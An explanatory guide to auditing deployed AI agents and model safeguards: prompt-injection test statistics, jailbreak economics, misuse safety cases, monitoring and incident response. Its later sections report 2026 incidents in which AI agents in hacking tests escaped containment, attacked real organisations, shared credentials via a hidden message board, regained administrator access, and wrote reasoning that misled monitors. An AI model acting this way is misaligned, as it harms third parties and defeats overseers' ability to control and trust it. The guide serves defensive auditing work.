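A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the tools it uses. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. But Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when it operated a screen than when it used tools such as email, so a buyer can't use a standard correction to convert results from one setting to another.

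Most models in the competition also ran with extended reasoning off. One model, Kimi K2, resisted the replayed attacks somewhat better with it on. If the retailer's supplier turns reasoning off to save money, the retailer will be using a different system from the one that received the published score.

A model's score also doesn't measure what a hijacked agent can do. If hostile emails deceive two support agents equally often, their models get the same score, even when one agent can only draft replies for a clerk and the other can open any customer's account. The retailer therefore has to test its own agent with the tools and permissions that agent has, even if the supplier has tested the model thoroughly.

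### How a test report can mislead

The easiest way to get a good score is to test with old or weak attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on all the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A supplier that tested Opus with only the Qwen3 VL attacks could truthfully report a perfect result. The retailer should ask when the testers wrote the attacks, and against which model.

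Trying each attack only once also makes a system look safer than it is. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single try, but only about a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

A low average success rate can hide a goal that attackers often achieve. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 20 goals and report that the support agent resisted 99% of the 2,000 attacks. All 20 successes involved the same goal, getting the agent to email a customer's records to a stranger. The success rate for that goal is 20%, so an attacker who concentrates on it has an 89% chance of success within ten tries. Using the 1% average, the formula would give less than 10%. In a real example from the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time overall, but contestants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final scores.

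The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. Contestants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The audit report should say what counts as an attempt and give the raw counts for each goal.

It should also give the share of ordinary customers that the agent served correctly during the test, since an agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score.

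### Repair and retest

Suppose the testers use a hostile email to get the support agent to reveal an invented customer's phone number, and the supplier responds by adding the email's wording to a filter. The filter will block that email in a retest, but it may miss a reworded one.

The testers should first repeat the original attack several times. If it worked half the time before the repair, a single attempt would still fail half the time even if the repair did nothing, but ten in a row would fail only about once in 1,000. They should then learn how the repair works and make fresh attempts at the same goal, with the same budget as before. Finally, they should run ordinary requests to check whether the repair stops the agent from helping real customers.

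The retailer should keep the successful attacks and run them again after every change to the model, instructions or tools. It should also withhold some of them from the supplier. If the supplier trains its model or tunes its filter on every known attack, a later test may show only that the system has learned to stop those particular attacks. OpenAI deals with this in its fixed jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data.

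If the testers can still get the phone number after a second repair, the retailer should stop adjusting the filter and limit what the agent can access. The lookup tool could return only the account of the customer who wrote in. The testers could then check that restriction directly.

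## Judging safeguards against users who want to do harm

Hijacking tests cover attacks by outsiders who write to somebody else's agent, but the attacker may be the person using the system. The retailer can supervise its staff, but it can't do anything about a criminal who opens an account with the model provider. The provider is mostly responsible for stopping that criminal through its safeguards.

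A British government test shows what a user could gain by getting past a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

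The simulated company had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so alert defenders might have kept them out. The institute also switched off the safeguards that members of the public face. But an attacker who could get around those safeguards would need very little money.

### The layers of defence

Providers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. One is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would be a serious gap if the model had no other protection, since a user can keep trying.

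Filters, often called classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and responses and block the harmful ones. This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
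| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Analysing security logs | Allow |

If the retailer's security agent ran on this model, it should be able to sort alerts, but the filters might block the retailer's authorised red team. These filters don't cover fraud without malware, although Anthropic has separate filters for some related activities. The retailer therefore can't infer from a good cyber safeguards score whether the model would help someone write 500 false refund claims.

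A ban achieves little if the user can open another account in five minutes. Identity checks can make that harder, but they are of little use if the provider never bans anyone. Many providers also want outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and some pay a bounty for each serious one.

A provider can also withhold its model's most dangerous abilities from the general public, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but when its cybersecurity filters flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams can apply to a verification programme to use Mythos's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI similarly planned to limit the use of GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

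If the retailer's security team gets this kind of access, the retailer takes on some of the provider's duty to prevent misuse. Vetting a company doesn't make all its employees trustworthy, and the filters that might have stopped an analyst with a grudge are now weaker. The retailer should give each analyst a named account, limit which networks the tool can reach, and have someone outside the team review the logs.

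### The institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a process for judging all these layers together:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a policy such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent it. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
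2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards, such as bounties, keep the others working.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-team exercises, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
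4. **Plan to test again.** People keep inventing jailbreaks, so a good result at launch may not last.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down its justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

The first step gives an auditor criteria, which many safety announcements lack. But the principles don't set a pass mark. No developer can prevent all misuse, so in the last step the developer has to decide how much is acceptable. A developer in a hurry to launch could follow all five steps and still set a lenient limit.

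### A safety case on paper

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. It considers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

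The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts judge representative of what such a novice would ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give) and records how long each tester needs. This gives a curve for each tester relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

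Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer doesn't carry them out. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester works for 20 hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking eight hours to replace, the developer records 44 hours.

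The next step estimates whether that much work would make people give up. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes each day, and E(r) the extra days needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If p is the chance of success after a given number of days, then:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

For example, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days. If evasion adds 45 days, the novice needs 75 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected model would give them in 30. Experts estimate how many people would keep going that long. The expected annual harm is the average chance of success multiplied by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist, and the remainder must stay below its limit.

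Finally, the developer promises to keep testing after launch and, if the estimated risk approaches the limit, to correct the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, because novices needed time to complete their attempts.

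### A simplified calculation

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to carry out a serious cyberattack. Without the model, 1% would succeed. With an unprotected version, 5% would. The provider will accept at most 10 extra successes a year. If the safeguards make 80% of these people fall back on unaided effort, the other 20% still get the model's full help:

| Situation | Successes without the model's help | Successes with its help | Total | Extra |
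|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model exists | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Safeguards turn away 80% | 800 × 1% = 8 | 200 × 5% = 10 | 18 | 8 |
| A shared weakness cuts this to 30% | 300 × 1% = 3 | 700 × 5% = 35 | 38 | 28 |

If the safeguards turn away a share s of people, the number of extra successes is 40 × (1 − s). Keeping that number to 10 or fewer requires the safeguards to turn away at least 75% of people, so they pass if they turn away 80% and fail if they turn away 30%.

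The weakness matters so much because attackers share ways to exploit it. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, hundreds of people can use it without doing the work that was supposed to discourage them.

A fast repair limits the damage. If attacks are spread evenly over the year and the weakness lasts one month, the annual total is about 9.7 extra successes, just under the limit. If it lasts two months, the total is 11.3. The provider could therefore exceed its limit if two such weaknesses occurred in a year, even if it kept its promise to respond within a month.

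### What providers and evaluators have done since

Companies and outside testers now do parts of this. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests). It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. An outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Total hours are less informative than the curves Clymer and colleagues want, because 1,000 people who each give up after an hour are a much weaker test than five experts who each spend 200 hours.

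*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures how much it costs to jailbreak four AI models. FAR.AI used a program that combined known jailbreak techniques, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyberattacks. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using it would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

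Someone might still be able to do it for less. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this isn't a rival's attack on its results. FAR.AI also says that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

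Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

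Anthropic responded within a month, but its customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A retailer whose agent depended on the model would have needed a tested replacement. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. A safety case requires this comparison, since the provider should count only the help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic had a strong interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor.

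Neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor *Path to Astra* estimates how many people would attempt an attack and how many would give up, or sets a limit on additional successful attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Without a threshold, an auditor can report that the safeguards improved but can't say whether they are good enough.

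### Weak points in the argument

The numbers in a misuse safety case are partly guesses, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. In the simplified calculation, the safeguards pass with eight extra successes. With 1,300 would-be attackers instead of 1,000, the figure rises to 10.4 and the safeguards fail. They also fail with 1,000 attackers if the unprotected model raises the success rate to 7% instead of 5%, which brings the figure to 12. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. An auditor should ask to see the result for the least favourable plausible values.

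The testers may also differ from the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, are paid large sums if they succeed, and own no shares in the company. This is a sensible way to overestimate what novices can do, but it leaves out professionals, such as the espionage group in Anthropic's threat report.

A more basic problem is that cyberattacks can be fast. The safety case assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and its one-month response depends on attacks being slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated network took less than a day. Someone who found a jailbreak that gave full access to such a model might finish an attack long before the provider completed its response. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle fast attacks. For these, a provider would need to detect and stop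 misuse within hours, so the auditor should test whether it can.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that look innocent on their own. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at considering several conversations together, with wider monitoring for high-risk users. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But an attacker could take longer than 30 days or split the task between two providers. Testers should therefore try to complete whole harmful tasks, using as many conversations and accounts as they like, instead of only counting how many obviously harmful requests the model answers.

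### When attackers can use another model

The simplified calculation assumes that people who can't get past the safeguards have no AI help at all, but they can try a provider with weaker safeguards or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. Once users have a copy on their own computers, the developer can't ban them from using it, and they can remove its refusal training.

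Suppose an open-weight model without safeguards raises the success rate of people without access to the stronger model from 1% to 3%. The 800 people whom the stronger model turns away now achieve 24 successes, and the 200 who get through still achieve 10, so the total rises from 18 to 34. Without the stronger model there would be 30 successes, so it now adds four instead of eight. This makes its provider's safety case look better, even though the total number of successes has almost doubled.

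Subtracting the baseline is still reasonable, because a provider can't prevent attacks that use somebody else's model. But four extra successes from one model don't show that the overall level of misuse is safe. If ten providers each stayed just below a limit of 10, they might together add nearly 100 successes. A government that wants to limit the total would need to set a combined limit or require a minimum standard from every provider, which is what FAR.AI proposes.

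Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks also depends on a baseline that changes over time. In one example, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been severe before anyone knew about the flaw, but today it would get the lowest rating because every scanner can find it. An auditor therefore needs to know when a rating was made.

### The cost to legitimate users

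Safeguards also stop people with good reasons for asking. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The filter it added after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. OpenAI warned that its extra checks for GPT-6 Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

Real attackers are so rare that most flags are probably false, as with the security agent's alerts. If one flag led to a ban, most banned users would probably be innocent, so Clymer and colleagues suggest temporarily suspending users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warning them, and finally banning them. This is fairer, but it gives a real attacker more chances.

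A provider should therefore report how often its safeguards block legitimate security work, as well as how often they stop attacks. The retailer can count how many of its own testers' authorised tasks the filters block. If they block 30 out of 200, the retailer can apply for vetted access or use another model, and it should record which model the testers used.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many developers give researchers no proper way to report a jailbreak, and that most existing programmes demand broad secrecy agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including instructions for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A promise to fix weaknesses within a month does little good if nobody reads the reports. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better in that anyone can submit a report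 without a secrecy agreement, although it doesn't pay them.

An auditor can test this part of the process with little effort. If the provider agrees, the auditor sends a realistic report through the public channel and records how long the provider takes to confirm the weakness, fix it and check the repair. The staff who handle reports should not know which one is the test.

### What reports of banned accounts reveal

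Some providers publish accounts of the misuse they have caught, as Anthropic does in its threat report. These accounts show what real attackers do, including methods testers may not have considered. They also show that the safeguards did not stop every attacker at the first request.

Published ban counts don't show how much misuse a provider missed. If a provider bans 100 attackers one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled. Or there may have been 1,000 attackers in both years, and the provider caught 10% of them the first year and 20% the second. The counts are the same whether misuse got worse or detection got better. A provider that stopped looking for misuse would report no bans, even if attacks continued.

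A ban also doesn't prove that the provider prevented any harm. The user may have already obtained what they needed or returned with another account. The provider also chooses which cases to publish, so it may favor those that make its staff look good.

An auditor with the provider's cooperation can get a better estimate by planting test accounts. Suppose authorised testers run 50 accounts that imitate known patterns of misuse, and the provider's ordinary process bans 30 of them. If the process also catches 60% of real attackers, then 200 real bans imply about 333 attackers, of whom about 133 are still active or left unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because the testers copied patterns that the provider already knew about. The auditor should also record how much harmful help each account obtained before its ban, since a provider could catch every attacker and still prevent no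 harm if the bans came after the attackers had finished.

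## Monitoring after the audit and learning from incidents

An audit's conclusions describe the system as it was during the audit. Suppose the retailer's auditor finishes in September. In October, the supplier moves the support agent to a new model, someone in marketing adds a paragraph to the agent's instructions, and an administrator lets it issue store credit. The audit report is then out of date.

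Each small change to a system adds to the risk that a security control will break. If each change had a 2% chance of breaking a control, 30 changes would have a 45% chance of breaking at least one. In a technical report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It advises organisations to keep attacking their own systems with AI red teams to check that the protections still work.

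### When a conclusion expires

The auditor should list, beside each conclusion, the changes that would void it. For the support agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What lapses | New work before anyone relies on it again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | Attack success rates; the share of customers served correctly | Replay stored attacks, make fresh ones and run ordinary requests |
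| New tool or data source | The list of worst plausible losses; attack success rates | Update the inventory and test the new tool's limits |
| Wider permission or higher limit | The largest possible loss | Someone with enough authority accepts the new risk; the auditor tests the new limit |
| New clerks, or customers in a new country | Results on human approval, or on attacks in the languages tested | Plant test refunds with the new clerks, or attack in the new language |
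| An incident or a failed control | Every conclusion that relied on that control | Find the cause, repair it and retest |

Most changes to a system invalidate only some of the audit's conclusions. When the model changes, the measured attack success rate no longer applies, but the test of the $5,000 refund cap still holds because the payment software is the same. Controls outside the model therefore take less work to keep under audit.

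The audit's conclusions also need an expiry date, because attackers improve even if the agent stays the same. The retailer might rely on conclusions about permissions for twelve months and on attack test results for three, matching AIUC-1's quarterly retests.

To detect changes to the support agent, a short program can compare its live settings every night with a copy saved at the audit. The security agent's supplier changes the model unannounced, so the retailer can replay the same 50 old alerts every week. If the agent's decisions on them suddenly shift, the supplier has probably changed the model.

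### What to measure between audits

New permissions are the easiest thing to count. Each should match an entry in the change records, so the target for permissions without a matching entry is zero.

Blocked actions are harder to interpret. A rise may mean that someone is attacking the agent, or only that its owner has given it a new task without the permissions it needs. Suppose the support agent's limits normally block four requests a day. If blocks occur independently, chance alone would produce eight or more about once every 20 days, but 12 or more only about once in three years, so 12 is a sensible level for an alert. One confused customer may cause several blocks in a row, however, so the retailer should check that threshold against its own records. A fall to zero is also suspicious, because the log may have stopped working. The retailer can check that the log still records refusals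 by making a harmless forbidden request once a week.

The retailer should also measure the time to detect misuse and the time to revoke the agent's access. With a limit of 50 account lookups an hour, the number of customer records that a hijacker can see is at most:

50 × (hours to detect + hours to revoke)

If detection takes six hours and revocation takes 20 minutes, the hijacker can see about 317 records. Halving the revocation time would protect eight records, while halving the detection time would protect 150. Many companies practise only revocation, probably because it is easier to rehearse.

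An average detection time based on past incidents will be too low, because it leaves out the incidents that nobody has found. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026 and the company didn't find it until August. The retailer should therefore stage harmless imitations of misuse at random hours, and report the slowest detection time and the number missed along with the average.

### A shutdown drill

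At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the auditor begins a drill on the live support agent. The auditor has prepared test orders that each qualify for a $1 refund to a card the retailer owns, and submits one claim a minute. Only the chief operating officer and the security chief know about the drill.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The first test refund leaves |
| 2:10 | Monitoring software alerts the duty manager to ten refunds on one card |
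| 2:18 | The duty manager opens the alert |
| 2:21 | The duty manager orders a stop and cancels the agent's credential |
| 2:22 | The payment service refuses the next refund |
| 2:31 | An administrator discovers that the agent can still send email, and cancels a separate credential for the mail tool |
| 2:45 | Two clerks take over the waiting messages |

The agent paid 22 refunds. At $190 each, a criminal would have taken $4,180, just under the daily cap. Detection took ten minutes, and the payment service stopped paying within a minute of the order to stop, but nobody looked at the alert for eight minutes. If the software automatically stopped the agent whenever an alert went unanswered for five minutes, the criminal would have received 15 refunds, or $2,850. A false alarm would only delay some overnight replies.

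The mail credential is a more serious finding because, for ten minutes after the order to stop, a hijacked agent could have kept emailing any customer data it had already read. The retailer should set up one switch that disables both credentials and repeat the drill.

### The break-ins of 2026

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets in a sealed environment, usually with the normal safeguards off. In 2026, models in several of these tests reached real systems. The tests were very different from a retailer's customer service system, but many of the controls that failed were ordinary ones.

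Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the first three to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor whose test environment Anthropic used. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the models did have access. One model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The third broke into a company's application and stopped after it concluded that the target was real. The fourth case, from January, involved the same contractor and the same kind of misconfiguration.

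Network isolation failed, and few other safeguards were in place. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. An engineer at either company could have prevented the break-ins by trying to reach an outside address before the tests began. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so a person watching the network would have had plenty of time to intervene.

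An ordinary audit might well have missed the fault. Interviews and documents would have indicated that the environment had no internet access, because both companies believed it. An auditor who tried to connect to the internet from the environment would have found the fault in minutes, but only if the audit's scope included the contractor's systems. Reading random transcripts would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that reached real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and an auditor would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

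Meta had a similar case, in which a model attacked a real company with the same name as a fictitious target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta also attributed the internet access to a mistake by the contractor, Irregular. One connection test at Irregular might have protected both customers, which is a good argument for auditing shared suppliers. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that Google has also disclosed that a model left a test environment and attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge, so monitoring must have failed there too.

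OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, now the subject of a lawsuit, is more troubling because its staff had several chances to stop it. The company gives most of the history in its technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later incident did not learn how significant the message board was.
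- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.
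- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own investigation to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the break-in. They warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

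Those executives could have ordered better monitoring, the on-call staff could have stopped the test in June, and whoever approved the restart in July could have waited. An auditor would probably not have found the software flaws that the agents exploited, since nobody knew about them. But many of the test workloads shared one credential, which an ordinary review of accounts should catch. An auditor could also have sent a test alert and asked the person on call what would justify stopping a test.

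OpenAI has since adopted a clearer rule, which expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to improve the monitor's detection of exactly this behaviour. A fairer test would use misconduct that the monitor's designers had not seen.

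The incident also suggests that an agent that can't finish a task properly may look for an improper way to finish it. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An instruction like "Clear the backlog by Friday" is risky if no permitted action will clear it, so the retailer should have its support agent pass a claim to a clerk after a few failed attempts.

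### The order of work in an incident

Suppose a customer tells the retailer that the support agent has emailed them a stranger's phone number. The retailer should work in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** The duty manager stops every copy, including test copies. This takes longer than people expect. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July and reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but found another version of it on 29 July.
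2. **Revoke credentials.** Administrators cancel the credentials that the agent used and any others it could have read. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier activity.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, emails, instructions and settings to a place where the people involved can't edit them. They also ask the supplier to keep the exact model version, which it might otherwise retire.
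4. **Trace the actions.** Investigators list each account the agent opened and each message it sent, and compare the agent's log with the mail server's. They should also search well before the first known case.
5. **Tell those affected.** The retailer contacts the people whose data leaked, and any company that the agent reached.
6. **Repair the cause.** Blocking one hostile email is not enough if the lookup tool can still open any account.
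7. **Retest.** Testers check the repair as they would after a red-team test. The head of customer service and the security chief then decide whether to restart.

The first three steps can conflict. Deleting the machine that runs the agent stops it quickly but destroys evidence, so administrators should suspend the machine or cut its connections instead. If they can't do that within a minute or two, stopping the harm matters more than saving the evidence.

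Victims may not know that anything has happened, which is a reason to take the fifth step before the company understands everything, despite the temptation to wait. Anthropic contacted all three organisations in its first three cases within three days of identifying the cases. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

OpenAI was much slower to inform Australia. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI's agents entered a health-insurance data portal in June, and that the government heard about the breaches almost three months later. The agents did not reach individual medical records. OpenAI apologised for not telling the government promptly. In another case, agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026).

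OpenAI's two-day pause in July shows why the repair and the retest need separate approval. Its engineers had closed the known route, but agents found another the day after tests resumed. OpenAI now plans to specify who may approve a restart. The retailer should require evidence that the agent can no longer cause the harm, because a list of completed repairs doesn't show that.

### What makes an AI incident hard to reconstruct

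A language model may act differently each time it gets the same input, so investigators can't always reproduce an incident the way they often can with an ordinary software fault. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the company's incidents from chosen points, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw. The model that had stopped when it recognised a real target kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. Investigators can use reruns to estimate how likely an action was, but they need the saved record to establish what the agent actually did.

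The agent's own explanation isn't reliable either. In July, Anthropic cited its models' written reasoning to argue that they had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but it still attacked when researchers gave it clearer evidence that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would read its answer. Investigators should check what a model writes about its motives against the record of its actions.

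Misleading reasoning can also fool automated monitors. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, on its past incidents. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled them into treating its environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A retailer that uses one AI to review another should therefore also have a simple program that checks only refunds, lookups and outgoing messages.

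People may also have far too many records to read. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company noticed them while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which led it to the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The wider search found nothing else as serious, although it relied on one of Anthropic's models to assess the behaviour of others.

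When many agents work together, no single transcript records everything that happened. At OpenAI, one agent would find a credential and another would use it in a separate test. The retailer should therefore give each customer's case a number that appears in the log of every agent and tool that handles it.

Outsiders can help only if the company lets them see enough. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks, including interviews with staff about confidential matters. By contrast, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) referred in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive to reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of its failures.

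### Who must report an incident, and by when

Some laws require reports about AI itself, but a deployer is more likely to fall under older laws on data breaches and security incidents.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
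| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities | As soon as they establish a likely link to the system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
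| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations report breaches of personal data to a regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware; they must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
| California's data breach law | Businesses tell Californians whose sensitive data leaked | 30 days after discovery; a copy to the attorney general within a further 15 days if more than 500 people are affected |
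| NIS2 | Essential and important entities report significant incidents | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that |
| DORA | Financial firms report major technology incidents | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| US securities rules | Listed companies disclose material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

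SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it might not cover break-ins like the ones that year. Most of its incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got around controls during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law applies.

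Europe's rules for general-purpose models fit such cases better. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, "without undue delay" means that developers who signed the code have five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Article 73 will affect the retailer mainly through its hiring tool, once the postponed rules for such systems apply in December 2027. As a deployer, the retailer would then have to report a serious incident to the tool's provider and the authorities.

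A leak by the support agent would usually fall under data breach laws. If the agent sends 300 European customers' names and phone numbers to a stranger and the retailer confirms this at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the retailer should plan to notify the regulator by 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The same leak might not trigger California's law, which covers names only when combined with more sensitive data, such as identity numbers or medical information. An auditor can rehearse the notification by giving the legal team an invented leak on a Friday evening and asking for a draft notice on Monday.

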